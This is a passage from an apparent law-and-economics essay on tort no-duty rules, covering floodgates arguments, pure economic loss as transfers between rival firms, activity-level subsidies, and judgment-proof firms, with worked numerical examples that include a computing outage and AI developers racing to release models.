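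However, a court shouldn't apply the average to a mass accident without checking whether it fits. The average covers large and small claims over everything from car crashes to defective products, so it doesn't separate the shared cost of proving fault from the cost of each person's evidence. Refusing one class of claims also might not save all of the "other expenses".

Claimants' costs may also be falling. Arbel (2025), in an essay that grew out of a forum for judges, describes an "AI litigation boom" and argues that courts could handle a rapidly growing caseload by carefully adopting AI tools themselves. If suing became cheap for claimants while defending and judging stayed expensive, more people with small losses would sue, and the gap that worried Shavell would widen. If AI lowered everybody's costs, more claims would pass the test.

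### Questions a court cannot manage

Henderson (1982), in *Process Constraints in Tort*, gives a reason for refusing claims that does not depend on their total legal costs. He argues that a liability rule can guide people only if they can understand it, check the facts it refers to and comply with it. A court must also be able to take the issues in an orderly sequence, a requirement he calls manageability.

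Henderson's example is a homeowner who sues a city because too little policing let crime rise and lowered the value of her house. To decide whether the police budget was reasonable, the court would have to consider the city's revenue, the needs of each district, and the merits of foot patrols and patrol cars. Each answer would depend on the others. A city manager can keep revising them until the plan looks sensible, but the parties to a lawsuit need fixed questions that they can win or lose on. Henderson would have the homeowner take her complaint to the city council instead. He thinks the usual bar on claims for economic harm, which would probably defeat her suit anyway, partly reflects this kind of difficulty.

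More parties can make the problem worse because the court must reconcile more interests. Henderson cites a 1954 case in which a federal appeals court found a denial of due process after a jury had valued 238 tracts of land from a huge volume of general figures.

A no-duty rule based on contract does well by these standards, because a utility knows who its customers are and a judge can check the list in minutes. Cuéllar's difficulty in drawing a boundary around the Porter Ranch gas leak shows how useful a clear line can be. But a clear line does not necessarily keep out the unmanageable questions. Whether Con Edison should have built a spare transmission line resembles the question of the police budget, since the answer depends on electricity rates and on everything else the company could have built. Whether an employee followed an instruction to shed load is a simple question of fact. New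 York lets customers sue, and both questions are just as hard in their cases.

Manageability is therefore a better reason for limiting which decisions a court will review than for limiting who may complain about them. Courts have drawn such a line before. Henderson describes how they once barred children from suing their parents for negligence, partly because no judge could say how a reasonable parent would raise a particular child. Many courts later allowed suits over activities such as driving, where being a parent raises no special question. He also warns against overstating his theory, since views about fairness and efficiency were the main influence on accident law.

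### Crowded courts and predicted floods

A new claim also takes up a judge's time and so delays other people's cases, a harm the claimant has no reason to consider. Levy (2013) reports in *Judicial Attention as a Scarce Resource* that federal appeals courts receive 330 cases a year for each active judgeship, more than four times as many as sixty years earlier, and that judges now spend much less time on some classes of case than on others. Most suits over a blackout would go to state trial courts, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

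Levy nevertheless doubts that judges should shape the law to limit their own workload. *Judging the Flood of Litigation*, published the same year, examines about sixty Supreme Court cases in which justices raised or answered a floodgates argument. She knew of only one earlier work devoted to the subject, a student comment by Stern (2003), *Federal Judges and Fearing the "Floodgates of Litigation"*. She considers floodgates arguments generally defensible when they are meant to protect Congress, the executive or the state courts from a wave of suits, because they rest on the separation of powers or on federalism. She finds no such basis for arguments about the federal courts' own workload. If a court accepts one of these, a person's legal protection depends on a guess about how many others will seek the same protection.

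She thinks courts should presume against workload arguments and manage their caseloads in other ways. Judges can dismiss weak complaints early, decide a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute, and penalise lawyers who file baseless claims. Congress can create more judgeships or restrict a type of suit.

These tools work best against bad claims, but a blackout may produce many good ones. Levy makes an exception for a flood of tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. She also thinks judges can more easily justify considering workload when they make policy than when they interpret a statute or the Constitution, though she would still prefer that they avoid it. A state court makes policy when it decides whether a utility owes a duty to strangers, and a disaster in a large city could produce a flood of the size Levy describes. Her objection therefore applies less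 strongly to *Strauss* than to the cases she studied.

Levy's evidence on whether floods of lawsuits arrive is more damaging. In *Bivens*, a 1971 case that let people sue federal officers for violating their constitutional rights, Justice Blackmun predicted "another avalanche of new federal cases". Levy cites Alexander Reinert, who counted 243 *Bivens* suits among 143,092 civil filings in five federal districts between 2001 and 2003, or fewer than two in a thousand. By then the Supreme Court had repeatedly refused to extend *Bivens*, which must have kept the number down. In 1985 the Court allowed prisoners to challenge guilty pleas they had made on bad legal advice, and 25 years later it observed that no flood had followed. Some floods do come, though, and Congress restricted prisoners' suits in the 1990s because so many were reaching the federal courts.

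These examples show that judges are poor forecasters, though none involves a mass accident, where the number of people affected may be known from the start. Levy therefore wants a judge who predicts a flood of cases to explain why they will come and why that many would be a burden. Kaye could have provided much of that explanation by counting the lawsuits already filed. New York generally gives an injured adult three years to sue for negligence, so by 1985 the deadline for most new injury claims from the 1977 blackout had passed. Con Edison could have told the court how many people had sued, how badly they were hurt, and how many were not its customers.

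## When a claimant's lost profit is another firm's gain

Adding up what the claimants lost can overstate the harm an accident does to society, because other people sometimes gain from it. When an accident closes a shop for a week, many of its customers buy from the shop across the street. William Bishop (1982), in *Economic Loss in Tort*, used this point to explain why courts refuse most claims for pure economic loss. He argued that much of that loss is a transfer, in which one firm earns the money that another would have earned. An injurer made to pay for transfers would owe more than the harm it did to society, and might spend too much on avoiding accidents.

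### A closed road

Suppose a trucking firm's tanker crashes and closes the road to a restaurant for three weeks. The restaurant loses $100,000 in profit, which is its lost revenue minus the food and other costs it avoided. Most of its customers eat elsewhere, and rival restaurants earn an extra $80,000 in profit. Restaurants as a group are therefore only $20,000 worse off. If the trucking firm compensates the restaurant in full, it pays five times the loss to society.

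The $20,000 leaves out the loss to diners, who may have driven further for a meal they liked less. If that loss was $10,000, society lost $30,000 in total, and full damages are a little over three times that amount.

Now suppose the firm could have prevented the closure by spending $50,000. Under strict liability it would do so to avoid paying $100,000, although the closure costs society only $20,000, or $30,000 with the diners included. Under negligence, a court that based the standard of care only on the loss to society would find it reasonable to omit the precaution, and the firm would owe nothing. A court that counted the restaurant's whole loss would mistakenly find the firm negligent. Courts could easily make that mistake because the restaurant will show the judge its own accounts but not its rivals'.

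In principle, the rivals could hand their $80,000 to the restaurant and the trucking firm could pay the remaining $20,000, but nobody could trace the extra diners. A court that has to choose between full damages and none will either overcharge the trucking firm by $80,000 or undercharge it by $20,000. Refusing the claim is the smaller error whenever rivals gain more than half of the lost profit.

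The restaurant still bears a loss that somebody else's carelessness caused. A defender of the rule can reply that over the years the restaurant will sometimes gain from its rivals' bad luck. That is a fair answer when a road is closed, but not when a single disaster shuts a business for good.

Transfers can also change the right level of care in a much larger accident. In the earlier example of a $5 billion disaster, a firm that had to pay only for injury and property damage bought precaution A but not precaution B, although B looked worth buying. But if rivals gained 80 per cent of the $3.5 billion in lost income, the disaster would cost society only $2.2 billion. B would then prevent $17.6 million of harm a year at a cost of $30 million, so the firm would be right not to buy B. A would still be worth its $10 million cost, and the firm would still buy it under strict liability.

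If rivals gain less than about 36 per cent of the lost income, however, B is worth buying, and a rule against lost-income claims leads the firm to take too little care.

### What it costs rivals to have room

Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer (2006), in *The Core of Pure Economic Loss*, describe the transfer view as the established wisdom in law and economics, but they think it omits two costs. One is the value of resources that stand idle, such as the restaurant's kitchen. The other is the cost of the rivals' spare capacity, since rivals can serve the extra diners only if they have tables and cooks available. Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer treat that capacity as a kind of precaution because it reduces the harm from an accident, and somebody has to pay for it.

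If the rivals had spent $50,000 on capacity kept for such closures, their net gain would be $30,000, society's loss would be $70,000, and full damages would be only about 1.4 times that loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer conclude that most cases of pure economic loss involve a real loss to society. Their conclusion is more convincing for power stations or harbour berths, where spare capacity is expensive, than for restaurants that would have had empty tables anyway. They also argue that a claimant may deserve compensation even when society has lost nothing, because someone may have paid for protection against a purely private loss.

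Another objection is that courts don't draw the line where the transfer argument would. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, agree that an injurer should pay the actual loss to society. They compare two workers who each lose a month's wages, one because a careless person injured him and the other because a careless person destroyed his workplace. Normally only the first can recover his wages. An Ohio court refused a claim like the second worker's in 1946, while Spain's Supreme Court allowed a similar one in 1986.

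Courts also compensate some losses that are matched by rivals' gains. If the tanker had knocked down the restaurant's wall, the restaurant could have claimed its lost profits along with the repairs, even though its rivals would have gained just as much. Nockleby points out that courts also award damages for purely financial losses caused by fraud, interference with contract and several other wrongs. They evidently regard lost profit as a real injury.

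### Oil in Boston Harbor

The leading American opinions of the 1980s defended the rule mostly on other grounds. In December 1979 the *Donau Maru* spilled fuel oil into Boston Harbor and kept another ship, the *Tamara*, from reaching her berth. The *Tamara* unloaded at a different pier, and her owners and charterers sued for the extra labour, fuel, transport and docking costs. Breyer (1985), in *Barber Lines A/S v. M/V Donau Maru*, assumed that the loss was foreseeable but upheld the dismissal of the claim. He relied on *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), in which the Supreme Court held that a charterer could not recover for losing the use of a ship for two weeks after a dry dock carelessly damaged its propeller.

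The transfer argument would have supported the *Tamara*'s claim. The owner of the other pier may have gained some docking fees, but the extra fuel and working hours were a real loss to society. Breyer listed Bishop among the scholars who supported the traditional rule, but he didn't ask whether anyone had gained what the *Tamara* lost.

Breyer's first concern was the cost of compensation. An oil spill financially harms blockaded ships, marina shops, their suppliers, the suppliers' employees and so on, each with a slightly different claim. Breyer cited estimates that accident victims received only 28 to 44 cents of each dollar that defendants paid, while people who insured themselves got back at least 55 to 66 cents of each premium dollar. Those figures are from the 1970s and 1980s, and the Chamber of Commerce's more recent estimate for lawsuits is 53 cents, close to the low end of the range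 for insurance. Breyer also expected most victims of financial harm to be businesses, which buy insurance anyway.

Some victims could protect themselves by contract instead, an idea Breyer took from the economist Mario Rizzo. Rizzo had replied to Bishop in *The Economic Loss Problem* (1982), calling Bishop's article important but so heavily qualified that its main point could be very unclear. Rizzo's *A Theory of Economic Loss in the Law of Torts* (1982) weighed the benefit of allowing recovery against the costs of litigation and of "channeling" losses through contracts. In Breyer's example of channeling, a dock owner agrees to compensate a shipowner if the dock becomes inaccessible. If spilled oil covers the dock, its owner has suffered property damage and can sue, and may be able to include what it owes the shipowner in its claim. If so, the polluter still pays for the shipowner's loss,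 but the court hears one case instead of several.

Channeling saves legal costs, but it doesn't remove transfers. If the dock owner had promised to cover lost profits, the polluter might still pay for profits that another ship had earned. Channeling also requires a chain of contracts leading to someone who can sue. A shipowner can bargain with a dock owner, but a restaurant has no contract with the owner of a public road. The martial arts school in Porter Ranch also couldn't have expected its pupils' families to insure it against their own evacuation.

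Breyer also worried that liability might be out of proportion to fault. If careless drivers had to pay for every delay they caused, he suggested, car insurance might become too expensive for the average person. Premiums would have to cover legal costs and inflated claims as well as real harm, and victims who expected compensation would do less to limit their losses. He admitted that judges lacked the facts to measure any of this, so he thought they should make exceptions for whole classes of claim rather than case by case.

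One such exception covers careless financial statements by people like accountants. Their carelessness doesn't physically injure anyone, so without liability for financial loss, accident law would give them little incentive to take care.

### A chemical spill on the Mississippi

Breyer could also draw on another recent ruling, about a chemical spill. In July 1980 two ships collided in a channel between New Orleans and the Gulf of Mexico, spilling about twelve tons of pentachlorophenol, a toxic chemical. The Coast Guard closed the channel for almost three weeks, and officials suspended fishing across 400 square miles. Forty-one lawsuits followed. In *State of Louisiana, Ex Rel. William J. Guste, Jr. v. M/V Testbank*, Higginbotham (1985) wrote for the majority of a fifteen-judge federal appeals court, which dismissed every claim before it for financial loss without property damage. The appeal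 did not include the claims of commercial fishermen, which the trial judge had allowed to proceed.

Higginbotham wanted a rule that people could apply before an accident. He thought foreseeability would not limit liability, because a delayed ship might miss its next cargo, which would hurt the shipper, the buyers and the buyers' customers. He also thought the threat of damages loses its effect once the damages are many times larger than the benefit of the unsafe practice. Finally, he argued that a business can insure its own income fairly cheaply because it knows how much it could lose, while an insurer can hardly price a shipowner's liability to everyone on the river.

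Judge Wisdom, writing for the five dissenters, accepted that more liability might at some point stop adding to the incentive to take care, but wrote that "in truth we have no idea" where that point is. Without data, he would rather risk imposing a little liability that had no deterrent effect than leave innocent people uncompensated. He also knew that shippers could readily buy the insurance, but was unsure that the victims could.

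Wisdom had the stronger argument about incentives. In the earlier accident model, doubling the damages halves the risk, no matter how large the damages already are, as long as the firm can pay them.

Wisdom proposed limiting claims with a test from public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights everybody shares, such as the use of a river. Claimants would have to show a foreseeable loss beyond the general economic disruption. The table compares his results with the majority's and adds a rough judgment about whether other firms gained.

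| Claimant | Majority | Dissent | Did others gain what the claimant lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed ships, for extra fuel and crew | No claim | Claim | Mostly not |
| Bait shops and marinas | No claim | Claim | Partly, if people fished elsewhere |
| Seafood restaurants | No claim | No claim | Largely, if diners ate something else |
| Commercial fishermen | Left open | Claim | Partly, if boats elsewhere sold more |

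Wisdom's results are closer to the transfer argument than the majority's, although he didn't rely on it. Breyer found Wisdom's examples ad hoc and could not see how to apply them to a tunnel crash. Asking who gained the lost trade would supply a principle that covers the tunnel crash, where a trucker's wasted fuel is a real loss and a missed sale may not be. But courts would need evidence about competitors' sales, the kind of fact Breyer thought they could not collect case by case.

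### When no rival can take the trade

The transfer argument applies only when a rival is open. During the New York blackout of 1977, a restaurant in Queens could not lose many diners to one in Brooklyn that also had no power. A shop that sold refrigerators may have made up its sales the following week, because those purchases could wait, but a restaurant could not make up the dinners it missed.

Sales lost near an accident can move to businesses far away, as long as the customers can still spend their money. Cuéllar recounts that the people who left Porter Ranch scattered to places dozens and in some cases hundreds of miles away. They presumably kept buying meals and medicine there, so some of what Porter Ranch lost was a transfer to businesses in other towns.

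The transfer argument can therefore conflict with the floodgates argument. When an accident affects more firms in the same trade, there are more possible claims but fewer rivals left to take the lost business, so each claimant's loss is more likely to be a loss to society as well. A court that refuses financial claims because a disaster stopped business across a whole region may be refusing them where the transfer argument is weakest.

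The transfer argument gives no reason to refuse claims for death, injury or destroyed property. When Julius Strauss fell down the stairs, no one else gained the health he lost. His doctors earned fees, but treating him took time they could have spent on other patients. Builders likewise earn money when a house burns down, but society has lost the house, and replacing it takes labour and materials that could have gone into something else. So the argument offers no support for *Strauss*, though it offers some for the gas leak ruling, which left the duty over injury and property damage in place.

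### A long computing outage

Suppose a careless update disables a widely used computing service, such as a payment system or an AI model built into many firms' products. In this invented example, the firms that depend on it lose $1 billion in profit and later recover $200 million from customers who waited. How much of the remaining $800 million is a real loss depends on how many competitors use the same service.

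| | A fifth of the industry uses the service | Almost the whole industry uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' loss after delayed sales | $800 million | $800 million |
| Rivals' gain | $600 million | $50 million |
| Loss to society | $200 million | $750 million |
| Full damages divided by loss to society | 4 | 1.07 |

If a fifth of the industry uses the service, there is a good case for excluding or heavily discounting lost profits. If almost every firm does, full damages are close to the true loss, and refusing the claims would remove $750 million of harm from the provider's calculations.

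As an outage continues, fewer customers will wait, but more will find a supplier that still works, if there is one. Other costs are real losses from the start, including overtime to clear a backlog, spoiled goods and wages for staff who cannot work. Some firms will also have paid for a second provider in case the first one failed, and Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer would count that kind of spare capacity as a cost. If a hospital's systems fail and a patient dies, the transfer argument does not apply to the family's claim.

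A court could therefore allow claims for extra expenses, and allow claims for lost sales only if the outage had also stopped the claimant's competitors. This rule would cover a class of claims, as Breyer wanted. Overtime invoices are also easier to check than estimates of lost sales. The rule would have allowed the *Tamara*'s claim, which Breyer refused.

Channeling might work better here than on a public road, because a shop has a contract with its software supplier, and the supplier has one with the computing provider. But if each contract limits compensation to a month's fees, very little of the loss will reach the provider. If an outage injured nobody and damaged no property, the provider would then, like Breyer's accountant, face few claims unless courts let strangers sue for financial loss.

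## Theory: no-duty rules as a subsidy to the scale of an activity

A no-duty rule may also let a useful business grow. A firm that owes strangers no duty of care can charge less and sell more, which is good if its business benefits people who do not pay for it. To test this defence, we must separate two choices that the accident model combined. A firm's care level is how much precaution it takes each time it does something risky. Its activity level is how often, or on what scale, it does it.

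### Taxis and pedestrians

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a liability rule can lead a firm to take the right care and still let it do too much of an activity. One of his examples is taxis that hit pedestrians. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ride costs $10 to provide, careful driving adds $1, and care cuts the expected harm to pedestrians from $4 a ride to $2. Competition keeps fares equal to the drivers' costs.

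| Rule | Do drivers take care? | Fare | Expected harm per ride left on pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | $10 | $4 |
| Negligence | Yes | $11 | $2 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $13 | None, because drivers pay for it |

Under negligence, drivers take care because careful drivers owe nothing. But careful driving still does $2 of harm per ride, which the fare does not include. Someone who values a ride at $12 will take it for $11, although it costs society $13. Under strict liability, the fare would include the harm and he would walk. A court applying negligence could in principle call his trip careless because it was not worth the risk. But as Gabriel Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, courts do not do this, and would struggle to judge what a trip was worth to the person who took it.

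With no liability, there are more rides and each one is more dangerous. Shavell therefore ranks strict liability first, negligence second and no liability last when the victims are strangers. The ranking changes when the victims are customers who know how dangerous each seller is. They will avoid a careless seller or insist on a lower price, so even no liability gives the right result. *Strauss* did the reverse, keeping liability towards customers and removing it towards strangers. Con Edison's customers also needed some legal protection, because they could not easily judge the risk of a blackout or change supplier, but a visitor on the stairs had even less influence over the company.

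American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. His earlier reasoning supports this argument, because even a slight excess of a common activity can cause a great deal of harm.

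Shavell's 1980 ranking assumes that lawsuits cost nothing and that nobody minds risk for its own sake. It also counts only the benefits to participants, such as a taxi's driver and passenger. If a taxi ride also helped people outside the taxi, there might be too few rides rather than too many.

### Hylton's four rules

In his theory of duty, Hylton compares the harm an activity does to outsiders with the good it does them, and matches the result to a legal rule.

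| Harm and benefit to outsiders | Rule | Effect on scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm so great that no amount of the activity is worthwhile | Property rule | Prohibits the activity | Driving against the traffic |
| Harm well above benefit | Strict liability | Taxes it | Keeping a lion in the backyard |
| Harm and benefit about equal | Negligence | Leaves it alone | Running a zoo |
| Benefit far above harm | No duty | Subsidises it | Rescuing a stranger |

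The subsidy is the money a firm saves on precautions. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm pays no damages but still pays for its precautions. A no-duty rule relieves it of that cost.

Hylton's scheme fits some decisions better than Shavell's. Due care never removes all risk, so if the remaining risk were enough to justify strict liability, courts would have to apply strict liability to nearly everything. Yet some courts have judged zoos by negligence while holding private owners of wild animals strictly liable. Hylton explains the difference by arguing that a zoo benefits the public much more than a privately owned wild animal benefits its owner's neighbours.

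Hylton's examples of subsidy give less support for exempting a utility or a chemical plant from a duty of care. In an 1871 New York case, a man threw a child clear of a train and was killed. The railroad argued that he had been careless of his own safety, but the court held that only rash or reckless conduct would defeat the claim. The court excused a lack of care for the rescuer's own safety, not for the safety of strangers. His other examples are football players, who owe their opponents no duty of care, and lawyers, who owe none to the other side.

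Hylton does not apply the subsidy argument to the burned warehouse, one of the cases behind *Strauss*. The water company in that case charged the city $42.50 a year for each hydrant. Hylton argues that if the company had to pay for fire damage, it would have to charge much more, especially near mansions and expensive commercial buildings. The city would pass the charge on in taxes, which the owners of cheap property might be unable to afford. This is a fair argument for leaving owners to insure their own buildings, but it is much weaker when applied to a tenant who falls on dark stairs.

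The subsidy argument itself also has a gap. Hylton assumes the harm to outsiders is modest and works out how the scale of the activity changes when the cost of care disappears, but he does not count the accidents that happen because people have stopped taking care.

### A product that benefits outsiders

Suppose a product costs a firm $90 million to supply and sells for $100 million, which is what it is worth to the buyers. Taking care would cost another $20 million and cut the expected harm to strangers from $60 million to $15 million. Care passes the Hand test because it prevents $45 million of harm for $20 million. Outsiders, who neither make nor buy the product, gain an amount *E*.

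Under negligence, the firm loses $10 million if it takes care. If it doesn't, it earns $10 million but expects to pay at least $45 million in damages, so it stays out of the market. Under a no-duty rule, it enters, takes no care and keeps its $10 million profit.

The gain to society, in millions of dollars, is:

*With care: 100 − 90 − 20 − 15 + E = E − 25*

*Without care: 100 − 90 − 60 + E = E − 50*

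Careful entry is therefore worthwhile if outsiders gain more than $25 million, and careless entry is worthwhile only if they gain more than $50 million. Careful entry is $25 million better than careless entry, whatever outsiders gain.

The government could get careful entry by keeping the duty and paying the firm slightly more than $10 million, since exactly $10 million would only cover its loss.

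| Outsiders' gain | Negligence, so no product | No duty, so careless entry | Negligence and a $10 million subsidy, so careful entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0 | −$30 million | −$5 million |
| $40 million | 0 | −$10 million | +$15 million |
| $80 million | 0 | +$30 million | +$55 million |

When outsiders gain $80 million, Hylton is right that a no-duty rule does better than negligence. When they gain $40 million, the product is still worth having, but the no-duty rule leaves society worse off than if nobody had sold it. The subsidy does better than the no-duty rule in every row. The payment only moves money from taxpayers to the firm, though collecting taxes has a cost. The no-duty rule would do better only if raising $10 million in taxes cost more than $25 million.

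Shavell makes a similar point about activities that are too large. He shows that when victims' behaviour also affects the risk, no liability rule can give both injurers and victims the right incentives, but negligence combined with a tax on the injurer's activity can. The tax reduces the scale of the activity, while the duty still makes the injurer take care. When an activity is too small, a subsidy increases its scale in the same way.

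A no-duty rule also subsidizes firms that do not need it. Suppose a similar firm earns $120 million. Under negligence it would take care and still make $10 million. Under a no-duty rule it stops taking care, and society loses $25 million without getting any additional product. If half the firms in an industry were like this one and outsiders gained $80 million from each product, the rule would be barely worthwhile. Society would gain $30 million from each firm the rule brought into the market, but lose $25 million because another firm stopped taking care.

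The no-duty rule also differs from a subsidy in who bears the cost. Taxpayers share the cost of a subsidy. The no-duty rule saves the firm $20 million by exposing strangers to another $45 million of expected harm, and the strangers who get hurt may not be the outsiders who benefit.

The best reply is that judges cannot grant subsidies. If the legislature won't act, a court that believes outsiders gain $80 million has to choose between no product and one made without care, and the second is better. But the judge would need to estimate what outsiders gain, how much harm they would suffer without care, and how many firms would leave if they owed a duty. Kaye had none of these estimates in *Strauss*. And Con Edison's regulator could have raised the company's rates to pay for precautions.

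### Whether liability closes useful activities

Businesses often say that the fear of lawsuits shuts down useful activities. A careful firm pays no damages under a perfectly applied negligence rule, so its fear of them must come from courts' mistakes, vague standards or strict liability. The $100 million product stayed off the market because precautions were expensive, not because of damages.

Suppose the product earned $115 million instead. With care, the firm would make $5 million and cause strangers $15 million of expected harm. If courts wrongly held it liable for more than a third of its accidents, its expected damages would exceed its profit and it would leave the market. It would also leave under strict liability, because it would owe the full $15 million. With care, the product adds *E* minus $10 million to society's welfare, so society is better off without it if outsiders gain less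 than $10 million.

Vague legal standards can lead firms to take too much care or too little. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models a firm that does not know how much care a court will require. The chance of escaping liability despite being careless weakens the firm's reason to take care. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance that a court will find the firm liable, and so may save it from paying for accidents that the precaution would not have prevented.

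Both effects can be seen in a firm whose current precautions leave $15 million of expected harm and which thinks a court is as likely as not to find it careless. Its expected damages are $7.5 million. Another precaution would cost $1 million and prevent only $500,000 of harm, so it is wasteful. If the precaution also cut the chance of an adverse finding to 40 per cent, expected damages would fall to $5.8 million and the firm would buy it. If it cut the chance only to 49 per cent, the firm would save about $400,000 in damages and refuse. With the same cut to 49 per cent, the firm would also refuse a $1 million precaution that prevented $1.5 million of harm, because it would save only about $900,000 in damages.

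Calfee and Craswell find that, other things being equal, the incentive to take excessive care is strongest when the harm at stake is largest. This gives some support to judges who worry about liability for disasters. Excessive care may also mean less of the activity. In their example, a railroad whose sparks set fire to fields can reduce the risk by fitting spark arresters or by running fewer trains.

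As with Grady's "sword of Damocles", the push toward too much care exists only if a careless firm pays for all of its accidents. To correct this, Calfee and Craswell would adjust the damages or the standard, for example by awarding a fraction of the loss. A no-duty rule sets that fraction at zero for strangers, which could be the right fraction only by luck.

A duty can also hold back an activity when courts make no mistakes. Weil quotes an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel of a factory that can prevent all its pollution with a taller smokestack costing $120. The factory makes $1,000 and does $110 of harm at low output, or makes $1,100 and does $130 of harm at high output. At low output, the smokestack costs more than the harm, so the law does not require it and the factory keeps $1,000. At high output, the law requires the smokestack, which would leave the factory only $980, so the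 factory keeps its output low.

| Rule | What the factory does | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Low output, no smokestack | $890 |
| No duty | High output, no smokestack | $970 |
| Strict liability | High output with smokestack | $980 |

In this example a no-duty rule beats negligence even though outsiders gain nothing. This is because the smokestack is barely worth building, so society loses only $10 without it. Strict liability does better still, because the factory pays for its pollution even at low output and so gains nothing by staying small. The example supports no-duty rules only where precautions cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent and the law cannot use strict liability.

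Some leading critics of broad liability would still keep liability close to negligence. George Priest, a Yale law professor, thought accident law had come close to making firms pay for everything. According to Gary Schwartz, Priest recommended returning to a negligence rule that weighs risks against benefits, and believed this rule would work in "controlling the accident rate".

The history of immunities supports the same conclusion. Geistfeld recounts that early common law usually protected careless people from liability. He writes that these protections became harder to defend in the twentieth century because many other activities had faced liability for years "without any apparent detrimental effect". This is a historian's impression rather than a measurement, and the law reports would contain little trace of any businesses that people never started because they feared liability.

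### Public benefit as a reason to limit a duty

Geistfeld nevertheless thinks social value can sometimes limit a duty. The law must recognise the value, and the rest of the negligence claim must not already protect it. As under the Restatement, the judge must also name the value and give reasons. Geistfeld's main example is whether a host who serves drinks at a party should be liable for a guest who then drives drunk.

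The benefits in *E* might meet Geistfeld's test, because a jury that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents may have no reason to consider people who gain from the product without buying it. But meeting the test would not automatically remove the whole duty. In the $100 million example, a judge would have to explain why benefits to outsiders justified careless entry when a subsidy could secure careful entry.

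*The Domain of Torts*, Stein's theory of how American courts already decide cases, gives public benefit a more limited effect. Stein imagines a man who puts a bouncy house in his backyard for his daughter's birthday. It blows onto a neighbour's porch and does $2,000 of damage. The chance of this was one in a hundred, so the expected harm was $20, much less than the fun was worth. Stein argues that a court would ignore that comparison because the benefit is purely private. The court would instead ask whether bouncy houses are a normal risk in that neighbourhood, and make the father pay if they are not.

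If an activity also benefits the public, Stein says, courts apply the Hand formula or something similar. So a firm whose activity has a public benefit normally faces a negligence rule, which still requires it to take worthwhile precautions. But Stein adds that the law sometimes reduces damages or grants complete immunity when the expected payments would discourage a useful activity. His examples include limits on compensation for medical malpractice.

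He opens with an 1873 New York opinion in which the judge wrote, "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," and reasoned that a neighbour injured by them gets his compensation from the general good. But the judge was excusing owners for damage they did "accidentally and unavoidably", which is very different from excusing gross negligence in a control room.

Weil objects that even negligence is too generous to firms, because victims bear the risk that remains after due care. In the $100 million example, a careful firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would face costs of $125 million. Under negligence it faces $110 million, because victims bear the other $15 million. Weil calls this an effective subsidy, whereas Hylton says negligence does not affect scale. They differ because Hylton assumes that outsiders' benefits roughly offset the remaining harm. Without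 such benefits, Weil is right, and a no-duty rule adds a second subsidy.

Weil also thinks negligence does too little to steer people towards safer ways of doing the same thing. A careful driver of a large SUV is more dangerous to pedestrians than a careful driver of a small car, but courts do not ask whether he needed an SUV. If he had to pay for every pedestrian he hit, he would have a reason to consider the smaller car.

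### Outsiders' gains and racing in AI

A frontier AI developer could make a strong version of the subsidy argument. If scientists used its model to find a cure, most of the value might go to patients who never paid the developer, so *E* could be very large. But the harm to strangers could also be very large, and Hylton's case for a no-duty rule requires that harm to be modest. Benefits that customers pay for do not strengthen the argument, because the developer already has a reason to provide them. A government that wanted more of the wider benefits could instead buy researchers access to models, on condition that the developer took specified precautions.

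Racing between developers weakens the argument further. Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping a month of safety tests. It would earn an extra $30 million, but $25 million of that would be profit taken from a rival. Skipping the tests would also add $20 million to the expected harm to strangers. Society would therefore gain $5 million and suffer $20 million of harm, a net loss of $15 million before counting outsiders' gains. The developer would still gain $10 million even if it paid for all the additional harm.

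Under a no-duty rule, the developer would keep the full $30 million. The rule would then subsidise a decision that was already too attractive, unless outsiders gained more than $15 million from having the model a month sooner. If the rival also skipped its tests, the two developers might win no sales from each other, and strangers would face the additional risk from both.

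## Theory: ruinous damages, limited assets and the reach of insurance

In most of the examples so far, the firm can pay whatever a court orders. After a disaster big enough to raise fears of a flood of claims, it often can't. Judges who worry about crushing liability see a firm's limited assets as a reason to reduce what it owes, while economists are more likely to worry that such a firm already has too little to lose.

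### Damages above a firm's assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning that they lack the assets and insurance to pay the damages a court could order. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if he had caused $30,000 of harm, so damages above his assets do not make him more careful. Shavell also gives the hypothetical example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm and then spend too little on running it safely, because it can lose only $100 million.

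In the earlier example of a $5 billion disaster, a firm with $2 billion of assets can pay for at most 40 per cent of the harm. Under strict liability, a firm buys precaution A only if it stands to lose more than $1 billion, and precaution B only if it stands to lose more than $3.75 billion. The firm with $2 billion therefore buys A but not B, and a firm with $400 million buys neither. Both firms make the same choices under negligence, where the lowest thresholds are $500 million for A and $3 billion for both precautions.

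Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability. Suppose due care requires both precautions and a careless firm pays for every accident. A firm with $3.2 billion in assets would buy both precautions under negligence, but only precaution A under strict liability.

Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. One reason is that a bankrupt firm cannot pay victims with money it has already spent on precautions, so the victims in effect bear part of that cost. This hardly matters in the $5 billion example, because the yearly chance of a disaster is at most 2 per cent and a dollar of care therefore still costs the firm at least 98 cents.

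### What a no-duty rule takes away

A firm pays damages equal to the claims the court allows or its total assets, whichever is smaller. A no-duty rule therefore weakens its incentive to take care only if the rule brings the claims below its assets. If every victim of the $5 billion disaster can sue, the firm with $2 billion loses all of it. If the court bars claims for lost income, $1.5 billion of claims remain and the firm still buys A. If only customers can sue, $250 million remains and the firm buys nothing. The firm with $400 million buys nothing under any of these rules.

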